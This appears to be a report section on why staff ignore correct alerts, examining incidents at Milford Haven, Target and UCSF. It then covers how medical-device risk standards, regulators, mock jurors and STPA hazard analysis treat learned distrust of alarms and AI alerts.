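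### Milford Haven: too many alarms at once

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that operators responded less effectively during the emergency because there were so many alarms, a condition engineers call an alarm flood.

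During an alarm flood, an alarm can reach the control room without anyone noticing it. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, so she can handle six a minute. If 20 arrive each minute, 14 go unanswered even if she believes every one. After five minutes she has a backlog of 70, which may include the important alarm. The investigator therefore has to ask whether the operator noticed the alarm before asking whether she believed it.

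Learned distrust also takes longer to develop than an alarm flood. It builds up through weeks or months of false alerts and can affect the response to a single alert on a quiet night. A flood can overwhelm a new operator within minutes, even if every alarm is accurate. Telling staff to take alarms more seriously might help with distrust, but it would not help an operator who already has more alarms than she can read. Limits on alarm rates address that problem.

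HSE's summary gives no sign that the Milford Haven operators disbelieved their alarms. Evidence of disbelief would include reports that the same alarms had often sounded without cause on earlier shifts. The summary instead describes problems that made the situation hard to understand. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Operators who accepted the valve reading were trusting a wrong indication, which is closer to overtrust than to distrust.

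HSE also lists findings that have little to do with alarms, such as poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Not every late shutdown is a failure to respond to an alarm. Staff here may have understood enough to stop but chosen to continue, though the summary does not establish this.

### Target: alerts that staff judged not urgent

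In late 2013, criminals stole details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, a US retailer, and personal information on up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack. It relies on media reports and expert analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation. Its account of the security alerts comes largely from Bloomberg Businessweek.

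| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software to move stolen data out; the security system FireEye sends urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update the software, FireEye sends more alerts, and data begins to leave the network |
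| 12 December | The US Justice Department contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

The system sent correct alerts, the first about two days before the data began to leave. The committee's staff concluded that acting on this information could have stopped the theft. The public accounts do not establish that a trained model produced the alerts.

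Some warnings also reached people who looked at them. John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, said in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2014) that some of the intruders' activity had gone to the company's security centre, where professionals evaluated it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quotes a company statement that the team decided the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up". Neither statement identifies exactly which alerts the staff examined.

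The committee's staff raise the possibility that the team took a FireEye alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". They support this hypothesis with no figures for earlier false alerts from FireEye and no statement from the analysts. They also note that the alert carried the generic name "malware.binary". An analyst could believe such an alert was accurate and still not realise how serious it was.

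Staff workload is another possible explanation. Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day, according to Mulligan, and software reduced these to a few hundred events for staff to review. The staff opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. At 300 events a day, the team would have reviewed about 3,600 between the first FireEye alerts and the Justice Department's call. Among that many events, a few important alerts could have received too little attention, whether or not the analysts distrusted FireEye.

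The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 113-531* records other possible explanations for the missed warnings. Questioning Mulligan, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that managers missed them because they lacked training, or because they were confident or complacent. Too much confidence in a company's defences is nearly the opposite of distrusting its alerts. Mulligan told the committee that several teams worked on data security and reported to different executives, which may have made it less clear who should respond.

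FireEye could delete malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had this function switched off at the time of the attack. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on a website about data breaches, quotes a Reuters report in which outside experts said that most FireEye customers turn the function off. They said the function was known for wrongly flagging data as malicious, which could halt a business's email and web traffic.

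Target's choice not to use automatic deletion is evidence that it distrusted that feature, but not necessarily the alerts. An alert may justify checking a file without justifying its automatic deletion. A company can reasonably make that choice, but it then depends entirely on its staff to respond. Target's staff did not respond in time, and the public record does not show whether previous false alerts were the reason.

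The same post makes a more direct claim of disbelief about another retailer, Neiman Marcus. During an attack there, intruders triggered almost 60,000 alarms, and staff ignored them because they considered them false positives. This account doesn't explain why staff believed that. They may have learned to distrust the alarms from previous false alerts, or they may have looked at these alarms and misinterpreted them.

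### The UCSF overdose: distrust and overtrust in one case

The strongest evidence of learned distrust among the four cases comes from a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare immune disorder, came in for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to receive one 160 mg pill of an antibiotic he took regularly. He swallowed about 39 instead. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

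Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, told the story in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), a report of a talk by Wachter, a simple error in entering the order changed the intended single pill to 38½. The hospital's ordering software, made by Epic, checked for such errors using rules rather than machine learning. In Wachter's account, staff dismissed the software's warnings about the overdose.

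The alerts were correct, and they reached people who could have corrected the order before anyone gave the boy a pill. The remaining questions are whether staff understood the warnings and whether they believed them.

There is good evidence that staff had come to expect useless alerts. *The Doctor*, an extract from the book on the publisher O'Reilly's website, describes how Jenny Lucca, the trainee doctor on the boy's case, found the alerts "a constant nuisance". Even ordering Tylenol, a common painkiller, every four hours for a child with a fever triggered one. She had taken ten hours of training and had used the same system in medical school, so unfamiliarity with the software is a poor explanation. *The Overdose*, a series of articles taken from the book, concludes more generally that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore alerts because there are so many. The Association of Health Care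 Journalists' report of Wachter's talk also describes clinicians as often overriding them.

This is close to the pattern that the learning model predicts, but a general history of nuisance alerts does not show what anyone thought when this warning appeared. Clinicians who dismiss alerts by habit, as some junior doctors in the Australian interviews did, may close a warning before they have understood it. Earlier nuisance alerts can create this habit, so a clinician may dismiss a new alert without ever deciding that it is false.

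The hospital's double check may also have contributed. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, another extract, explains that Benjamin Chan, the children's pharmacist, had to approve each doctor's order before it went to a nurse. Even if neither distrusts the software, a doctor who knows that a pharmacist will review an order may take a warning less seriously, and the pharmacist may assume that the doctor meant to order an unusual dose.

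The nurse who gave the pills made the opposite error and trusted the computer too much. According to *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), a report by the Boston broadcaster GBH, the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She then scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the order was for 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, unwrapped the pills and gave them to him.

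The scan could confirm only that the pills matched the order, not that the order was right, so she trusted the result more than it deserved. A correct warning had already failed to stop the order, and she then dropped a justified doubt because of a misleading confirmation. Staff needed to know which messages to trust, because general advice to trust the computer more, or less, would have helped in one of these situations and made the other worse.

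### The missing machine-learning case

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an incident in which a trained model sent a correct alert, the recipient disbelieved it because of earlier false alerts, and harm followed. Such a case would most likely appear in incident databases, court records or news reports. The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that this harm is rare, because it is unusually hard to see.

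It can be hard to tell whether ignoring an alert caused a patient's death, because patients who trigger alerts are often already ill. Suppose that prompt treatment after a true alert reduces the risk of death from 20% to 15%. If staff ignore 100 such alerts, about 20 patients die instead of 15. Failure to act has caused about five deaths, but nobody can tell which five. A reviewer looking at any one of the 20 deaths would find a seriously ill patient who might have died anyway. Comparing large groups of patients could reveal harm that a series of individual investigations might miss.

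In the UCSF overdose, the error and its link to the injury were easy to see. A boy who had come in for a colonoscopy swallowed half a cup of pills and had a seizure within hours. An ignored deterioration alert leaves no such physical evidence. The patient's record may show only that staff recognised an infection late, and a reviewer may classify the case as a delayed diagnosis without looking at the alert log.

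A reviewer who finds the alert may still not learn whether fixed rules or a trained model produced it. Clinicians often see a coloured flag or a score and have no reason to know which it was. The log may not show why a user dismissed an alert, and if the user left it unanswered, the log may have no entry for the response at all.

Incident reporting can also capture the opposite failure, in which a person follows a model's wrong answer, more easily, because there is a faulty output to report and an action to trace. When a person does not act on a correct alert, the software has worked as designed, so staff may see no technology incident. The patient and family may not know that the alert existed, so they cannot complain that someone ignored it.

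The people who know why an alert was ignored have reasons to keep quiet. A nurse who says she no longer believed the alerts may appear to be admitting negligence, even if most of the alerts were false. A hospital that publishes her explanation draws attention to its decision to keep using a system that staff had stopped trusting. The supplier can point out that its model was correct, but doing so blames a customer and invites questions about the false alerts.

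## How risk-management standards classify an ignored alert

Before anyone gets hurt, a manufacturer has to consider how staff might ignore its alerts. Most makers of medical devices do this under ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for them, and record the results in a risk file. How the file describes an ignored alert affects what the manufacturer does next. A warning in the manual may seem enough if the recorded cause is a careless user, but a record of many earlier false alerts gives the manufacturer a reason to change the alerts.

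### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A sequence of events can turn a hazard into a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard.

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The hazard is the loss of this function. In the sequence of events, the battery runs down and the patient misses a check-up. The hazardous situation arises when the patient's heart goes into a dangerous rhythm and the device cannot respond, and the harm is brain damage or death. The disease, not the device, injures the patient, because a function the patient depended on is missing. An ignored alert does harm in the same way.

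ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The final draft of ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices (ISO, 2026) contrasts this with general AI standards, which define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under the general definition, a supplier's risks could include losing a contract because nurses dislike its alerts, but ISO 14971 requires the supplier to consider whether those alerts could lead to harm.

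ISO 14971 divides the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

Probability of harm = P1 × P2

Suppose in 1,000 patient-days a model sends true alerts for 16 patients, staff ignore four of them, and one of the four suffers serious harm from the delay. If the hazardous situation begins when an alert goes unanswered, P1 is 4 in 1,000 and P2 is 1 in 4. An analyst could instead define the hazardous situation as beginning when the model sends the alert, which would make P1 16 in 1,000 and P2 1 in 16. The probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 either way, but the second version includes the failure to act in P2, where a reader may mistake it for an effect of how ill the patients were.

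### Where the failure to act belongs

"User fails to act on alert" usually fits better in the sequence of events than among the hazards, where analysts often enter it. The failure harms nobody by itself. A nurse who dismisses an alert about a healthy patient has failed to follow the procedure, but the patient is unharmed. Harm occurs only if the patient is ill, the warning does not lead to treatment and nobody else notices in time.

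The difference affects more than the wording. An entry that starts with the failure to act has no place for the weeks of false alerts that came before it, so the manufacturer may never consider them. This is how one complete row of a risk file might look for the hypothetical ward:

| Part of the row | Entry for the deterioration alert |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The alert function does not give an effective warning |
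| Sequence of events | 1. The hospital chooses a threshold at which most alerts are false. 2. For several weeks nurses answer alerts and usually find nothing wrong. 3. They come to expect that the next alert will be false. 4. A patient develops an infection and the model sends a true alert. 5. The nurse dismisses it, and nobody else checks the patient for three hours. |
| Hazardous situation | A patient has an untreated infection on a ward that relies on the alert to detect deterioration |
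| Harm | Organ damage or death because treatment came late |
| Severity | Up to death |
| P1 | The probability that a patient deteriorates, the model alerts and nobody acts in time; alert logs and patient records can supply evidence |
| P2 | The probability that the delay causes organ damage or death; studies of early and late treatment can supply evidence |
| Possible risk controls | Fewer false alerts; a second alert to a colleague if nobody responds; regular observations that do not depend on the model |

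Other analysts might reasonably word the hazard differently, for example as late diagnostic information, but the row should still include the false alerts and the sick patient as well as the nurse's decision. Analysts can use STPA, a hazard analysis method, to find further causes, such as pressure from other tasks.

The words "relies on the alert" matter in the description of the hazardous situation. Suppose nurses measured every patient's pulse and blood pressure every four hours before the hospital bought the model, and still do. A patient whose alert they ignore is then about as safe as he would have been without the device, and the hospital has mainly lost a benefit it paid for. If managers extended the interval to eight hours because the model now monitors the patients, an ignored alert leaves him worse off than he would have been without the device. The model and the nurses' behaviour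 are the same in both cases, but the device has added to the danger only in the second. A manufacturer therefore needs to know how hospitals change their routines after installing its product.

### Use error, abnormal use and foreseeable misuse

*Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (Strigini and Gadala, 2020) reviews IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, and several related standards. It reports that a "use error" under IEC 62366-1 can be an action or a lack of action, provided that the result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Dismissing a true alert can therefore be a use error even if the nurse read the screen correctly and pressed the button she meant to press.

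The standard distinguishes use error from "abnormal use", which is a deliberate act or omission that goes against normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent by changing the user interface further. To tell the two apart, an interviewer can ask users after a usability test whether they understood the correct use and consciously decided against it. The distinction matters because, as Strigini and Gadala explain, the usability standards help designers identify risks from abnormal use but not assess or reduce them.

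This interview question gives odd results for ignored alerts. Suppose the manual tells nurses to examine the patient after every alert. The nurse on the surgical ward knew this but chose to continue her medication round, which sounds like abnormal use. A doctor who closes the same alert by habit makes no conscious decision, so the doctor's action is a use error. Both may have learned their behaviour from the same false alerts, yet a manufacturer might analyse the doctor's case and set the nurse's aside.

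Strigini and Gadala make a similar objection with another example. A user who finds a monitor's alarm dangerously distracting deliberately widens its limits so that it sounds less often, and it then fails to sound when a patient's condition becomes dangerous. The choice was deliberate, but the user may have made it for safety, and the manufacturer could have made it less likely by reducing false alarms. Strigini and Gadala conclude that usability engineering should cover such behaviour.

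A manufacturer could still disagree, because the definition refers to risk control through the user interface, whereas the number of false alerts depends mainly on the model and its threshold. On a literal reading, a company with a clear, well-tested screen could say that it had done all it could. That argument is hard to defend under ISO 14971, which also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether deliberate or not. Decades of experiments on the cry-wolf effect have shown that some people ignore alerts that are usually false, so a manufacturer can hardly call this behaviour unpredictable.

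Misclassifying an ignored alert can also lead to the wrong fix. The guidance accompanying IEC 62366-1 gives the example of a user who disregards a warning symbol and lets a portable device's battery run out. It attributes the error to a symbol that did not attract enough attention. Strigini and Gadala point out that the user may have seen the symbol but learned from experience to ignore it. In that case, a brighter or louder warning would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

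### Alarm systems that reduce vigilance

The alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 addresses the problem more directly. Its explanatory annex says an alarm system can itself be hazardous to patients if it fails to warn of danger, causes an inappropriate response, reduces vigilance or interferes with the operator's work. Too many false alarms can make the system less effective, and so can alarms that are accurate but unhelpful. The annex calls the latter nuisance alarms, and they correspond to nonactionable alerts.

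The annex also offers a useful minimum test, which is whether operators are more likely to notice a problem and respond correctly with the alarm system than without it. A hospital could fail this test even with an accurate model. If nurses found 12 of 20 deteriorating patients on ordinary rounds, but only 10 of 20 after the hospital introduced alerts and cut back the rounds, the alerts would fail the test even if the model had flagged 16 of the 20.

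The designers' task is harder than the annex sometimes suggests. The annex recommends algorithms that minimise both false alarms and missed events, but Strigini and Gadala object that this hides the trade-off between them. The annex also recommends that designers find a balance that benefits patients overall. This is better advice, though designers must still decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed event.

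IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarm systems in electrical medical equipment, such as bedside monitors, so it may not formally apply to a model that runs on a hospital's servers and sends messages to phones. Such a model also differs from equipment like an infusion pump, which delivers a drug and has an alarm to protect the patient against faults in the pump. A deterioration model only produces alerts, so if staff ignore them, it has no benefit left to outweigh its risks.

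### Two guides for machine learning

ISO 14971 applies to all medical devices, and two guides explain how to use it for machine learning. The British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) jointly produced the earlier one, BS/AAMI 34971, *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). The newer guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, builds on the American edition of the first, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by NSF, a certification and consulting organisation.

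| | BS/AAMI 34971:2023 | ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | In effect from 31 May 2023 | Published in June 2026 |
| Relation to ISO 14971 | Guidance, with no added requirements | Guidance, with no added requirements |
| Examples | Tables of hazards and events, and of the path from hazard to harm | A larger table of that path, with 15 rows |
| Generative AI | No exclusion in its scope | Excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI |

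Both guides mention overtrust. According to NSF, the newer guide lists it in a 15-row table of subjects that also includes data quality, overfitting and bias. Neither NSF's review nor the public preview of the 2023 guide mentions undertrust or ignored output. The complete documents could still cover ignored alerts without using the word "undertrust", perhaps under "functionality" or "diagnostic information", which are both in NSF's list of subjects.

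The attention to overtrust may reflect the examples regulatory specialists have in mind. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for device-approval professionals, describes a partly automated car that drives 100,000 kilometres without an accident. By then the driver may trust it too much to take back control in time. Deterioration alerts give users the opposite experience, since the nurse in the ward example sees about six errors for every success. A risk team that thinks mainly of the car will look for overtrust and may overlook users who have learned to ignore alerts.

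A manufacturer can't excuse a gap in its risk file by saying that the guide didn't list the problem. NSF notes that the newer guide's list of hazard questions is explicitly not a checklist. ISO's final draft recommends that the risk team include people trained in usability engineering and people who understand the clinical workflow. Someone who knows how a ward works at night should be able to predict what will happen when most of a model's alerts are false.

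The newer guide's exclusion of generative AI is difficult to apply. NSF calls it self-contradictory, because large language models fit the guide's own definition of a machine-learning model. It also finds the boundary unclear for mixed systems, such as a language model restricted to sorting cases into categories. A deterioration model that calculates a score from pulse and blood pressure is clearly within scope. If a later version uses a language model to read nurses' notes before calculating the score, the guide no longer applies on a strict reading, although the alert on the nurse's phone may look the same. ISO 14971 and every event in the example row still apply, but the manufacturer loses the more specific guidance.

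NSF's most practical complaint is that the guide names risks but seldom explains how to measure them. For ignored alerts, the missing measurement is how often users respond to true alerts, which is needed to estimate P1. More specific advice on users may come from IEC 62366-3, a planned guide to usability engineering for AI devices. The German standards body DIN lists the project as *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices*, with a start date of 3 August 2026.

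### The user's error or a design failure?

There is a serious case for holding the user responsible. The alert was correct and on time, the nurse read it, and checking the patient would have taken a few minutes. Professionals often have to do repetitive work that only occasionally proves useful, such as counting swabs after an operation. If a manufacturer were held responsible for every dismissed alert, it might send fewer alerts than patients need.

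Ignoring an alert looks more like a design failure if other people would have done the same. If 25 of 30 trained nurses with the same history of alerts would dismiss the seventh alert, replacing or retraining one nurse will change very little. Her own judgement is a better explanation if only one in 30 would dismiss it. The hospital may share the responsibility, since it often chooses the alert threshold and always chooses how many nurses are on duty.

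The usability guidance states that "it is inappropriate to blame the user when problems occur". Strigini and Gadala agree that designers should stop blaming users, but they warn that the standards then place too much of the blame on the user interface. Cry-wolf behaviour can develop even when the screen is clear, because it is caused by the algorithm's accuracy and the user's past experience. On this view, a design failure can begin long before anyone designs the interface.

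The stronger position is that a risk file should include predictable behaviour in the design analysis, even if the user deserves some blame. The file is meant to prevent future injuries, and a manufacturer can do that without deciding who was at fault for a past one. The manufacturer should also be wary of relying on a new line in the manual telling users to answer every alert. This would make each dismissal a clearer breach of instructions but do almost nothing to lower P1.

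### How regulators treat the question

European and American regulators focus more on people who trust AI too much than on people who trust it too little. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of a tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. The article does not name the opposite tendency, and a nurse who dismisses an alert seems to be using the power it gives her.

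Article 14's broader terms can still cover undertrust, because they require that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. A nurse who thinks the alerts are never right, when one in seven is true, has misunderstood the system's capacities. A provider that hides the real PPV from her, or never lets her find out which alerts were true, makes that misunderstanding more likely.

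These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers confirmed in May 2026 that such devices can fall under the high-risk rules. The rules take effect for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* lists the European standard on human oversight under Article 14 as a draft, so there is still time for it to address ignored output as well as automation bias.

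In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. This nonbinding guidance classes software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, or if it looks for deterioration in hourly measurements of pulse and blood oxygen. One reason is that these alerts support urgent decisions, and a clinician is unlikely to have time to independently review the basis for an alert.

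The FDA says that automation bias, which it describes as over-reliance on an automated suggestion, increases in urgent situations, where time is short. It divides the resulting errors into commission, which means following incorrect advice, and omission, which means failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The nurse who ignored a prompt fits neither description. She was also short of time, but after six false alerts she dismissed the message to save time instead of acting on it. Time pressure can lead people either to over-rely on software or to dismiss it, and their experience with the system probably affects which they do.

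Under the guidance, drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings can fall outside the definition of a device if the clinician can review the basis for them. Drug alerts like those Ancker and colleagues studied, which clinicians almost always dismiss, could therefore be exempt from the device rules that apply to a sepsis alert. The FDA does recommend that developers of exempt software avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, which may make a useful warning easier to recognise.

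### What mock jurors think

A court, unlike a risk analyst, has to decide whether a particular person is liable for a particular injury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants tended to see the radiologist as more culpable if an AI system had detected the abnormality. Bernstein said that missing something AI had correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

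The result fits earlier American research. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 adults one of four stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and the patient then came to harm. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the American evidence shows that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. They add that in some legal systems court-appointed experts decide these cases instead of jurors.

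A lawsuit over an ignored alert would start from the one alert that was correct. Jurors would know that the patient died, but they might hear little about the six false alerts earlier that night. Learning the error rate can change their view. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong. A hospital's record of false alerts could therefore help defend a nurse, but it could also be used as evidence that the hospital should have changed the alert threshold.

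How staff use the system also affects blame. In a later experiment by members of the same team, nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors seem to have been more forgiving when the radiologist took more care before disagreeing with the AI, which suggests that they would blame a nurse less for dismissing an alert after examining the patient than for dismissing it without doing so. AJMC (2026), a medical news publisher, cautions that the study cannot predict the outcome of real cases.

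Fear of such verdicts might persuade some clinicians to answer more true alerts, but it would also give them a reason to act on false ones. A radiologist who expects jurors to side with the AI may order another scan for every abnormality it marks, even those she is confident are harmless. A nurse with seven alerts and a full medication round cannot protect herself so easily, because each extra bedside check delays another patient's medicine.

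## Tracing the causes with a hazard analysis

To prevent more missed alerts, a hospital has to find out why a competent nurse would ignore a correct alert and who could change the conditions that led her to do so. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding this out before an accident happens. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from a theory of accidents that Leveson published in 2004. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real systems.

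The theory treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended, because together they fail to keep the system in a safe state. In the hypothetical ward case, the model calculated a correct score, the phone delivered the alert and the nurse read it, yet the patient went without help for three hours.

### The four steps of STPA

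The analyst first lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as a patient's death, and then the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. On the ward, one hazard is that a deteriorating patient is not assessed. Because the definition assumes worst-case conditions, the analyst can't delete this hazard on the grounds that most patients would recover anyway. The ISO 14971 term for this is "hazardous situation", so a manufacturer that uses both methods has to translate between their terms.

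The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team or software. It sends control actions to the process it controls and gets feedback about it. The nurse's control actions include assessing the patient and calling a doctor, and her feedback includes the patient's appearance, the measurements and the alerts. The managers who decide how many nurses are on duty and the team that sets the alert threshold are above her in the diagram. That team also needs feedback, such as how often nurses respond to alerts.

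Every controller acts on a process model, which is its beliefs about whatever it controls. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a guide to using STPA for AI, explains that a person's process model also includes beliefs about the software she works with. Undertrust is an error in this process model.

Rismani and her colleagues add that software can change its place in the diagram. An alert system normally gives clinicians feedback, but if a hospital orders them to follow every alert, the system in effect controls them.

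In the third step the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types, shown here for the nurse's action of assessing a patient:

| Type | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The nurse does not assess a deteriorating patient after a correct alert |
| Provided | The nurse leaves a patient who needs urgent treatment to answer a false alert about someone else |
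| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse assesses the deteriorating patient three hours after the alert |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The nurse ends the assessment before she has measured the patient's breathing rate |

Failure to act usually belongs under "not provided", and a late response belongs under the third type. The table also covers harm from responding to a false alert, so an analyst who completes every row is less likely to fix the failure to act in a way that causes harmful responses to false alerts, or the reverse.

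A full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type, the control action and the context that makes it unsafe. *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* gives the example of a physician prescribing a drug, which is dangerous only in some contexts, such as when the patient is allergic to it. Similarly, leaving a healthy patient to sleep is not unsafe, even if the manual says that nurses must answer every alert.

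The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct action might have no effect. The cause can lie in any of four places. The controller may act wrongly despite adequate feedback, as when the nurse reads a correct alert and dismisses it. She may get no feedback because her phone battery is dead. Her call to the doctor may not go through. The patient may not respond to the treatment the doctor starts.

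Learned distrust is a case of a controller acting wrongly despite adequate feedback. That classification only restates that the nurse didn't believe the alert, so the analyst also needs to ask why she didn't believe it and who could have changed that. To answer, the analyst has to trace the diagram upward to the people who chose the alert threshold.

An analyst can turn each unsafe control action into a requirement. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives patterns for this, such as "the controller shall provide" a certain command in a certain situation. On the ward, the requirement would be that the nurse shall assess the patient when the alert is correct. She can't follow it, because she doesn't know whether an alert is correct until she has assessed the patient. A requirement she could follow would have to cover every alert, including the many false ones. Whether that is realistic depends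 on how many false alerts the model and threshold produce, which she doesn't control.

The method takes time. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* identified 108 unsafe control actions for 21 control actions in a radiotherapy system. The analysis took three online meetings with the clinical team and then a review in person. Each unsafe control action can also have several loss scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, describes a more formal way to write these scenarios. It is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but it has more steps and takes longer to teach.

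### Comparison with SHARD and failure mode analysis

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) follows information as it moves through a system. At each point the analyst applies five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Omission" means that a service never arrives. It resembles "not provided" in STPA, but the analyst looks for it in the flow of information. If the service is the model's alert, the analyst will find no fault, because the alert arrived on time with the right content. The analyst will find the failure to act only by treating the nurse's assessment as a service too.

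An analyst can also use both methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. The paper uses SHARD to find technical and procedural deviations and STPA to find unsafe actions by users. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading the system's state rather than from broken components.

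In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component could fail and what would follow. This works well for a dead phone battery or a crashed server. The analyst can also enter "nurse does not respond", but the method includes no step for tracing that failure back to the weeks of false alerts that came before it. Stefanakos and colleagues consider methods that focus on component failures less suited to hazards that arise from use.

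Leveson and colleagues say the underlying problem is that people confuse reliability with safety. A badly designed system might, for example, reliably prevent allergy information from reaching the pharmacist. The ward's model is also reliable in this sense, since it sends false alerts exactly as its threshold requires.

### Lost trust at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 inpatient and more than 1,300 outpatient facilities. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the alerts and reminders in the VA's new patient-record software, made by Oracle. Fixed rules, rather than machine learning, produce these alerts. About a third are called "model rules", meaning standard rules that the vendor supplies to all its customers.

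Nobody had done an effective hazard analysis of the system before. Leveson and colleagues write that virtually every industry except healthcare uses hazard analysis. That overstates the gap for medical devices, whose makers work under ISO 14971, but they also note that the United States doesn't explicitly require safety design or certification for most other hospital software.

In UCA-10, one of the unsafe control actions, a clinician does not order a diagnostic test even though the patient has a documented symptom for which best practice recommends one. In the main scenario, the software recommends the test, but the clinician doesn't trust the alert. Earlier rule updates had caused incorrect alerts. Clinicians also often have to accept or sign off on an impossible task before they can move to the next screen. As they see more alerts they believe are wrong, they stop expecting usable information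 from the system.

Thomas and colleagues based many of their loss scenarios on interviews with experts, but these scenarios describe what could happen. They do not show that a particular clinician skipped a test for this reason, or how often clinicians do so.

The same test could also be missed for reasons that more trust in the alerts would not prevent. Two rules may give contradictory advice, and a clinician who can't tell which is current may follow a familiar but outdated practice. A trainee may not see an alert that a fully qualified doctor would see. Or the clinician may order the test, but the order may not reach the right person.

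Clinicians may also dismiss alerts out of habit. Thomas and colleagues describe clinicians who see so many alerts that they close them to get their work done, though the unsafe control action in that case is a different one, giving a patient a dangerous treatment. An alert about a serious interaction may look the same as a trivial one, so the clinician may not realise that it contained useful information.

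### Why the incorrect alerts continued

The loss of trust can be traced up the control structure to the team that maintains the rules. A rule can break when an order is renamed or a set of medical codes changes. The team usually finds out only if a clinician reports the problem, and one member explained that "if nobody submits a ticket, we just don't know that". Clinicians who no longer believe the alerts have little reason to report another wrong one, so the team may not learn of the fault that caused the distrust.

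This dependence on users is common. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues in which 93% of chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, reported at least one malfunction in their alert and decision-support systems in the previous year. Users' reports helped 83% of them discover malfunctions, while reviews of performance data helped 21%.

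At the VA, nobody has the formal job of checking whether a rule is still useful. Specialist groups called clinical councils request rules, and the technical team writes them, but neither has to follow up on how the rules perform. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced users voluntarily do some of this work. Many other groups wrongly assume the technical team owns the rules.

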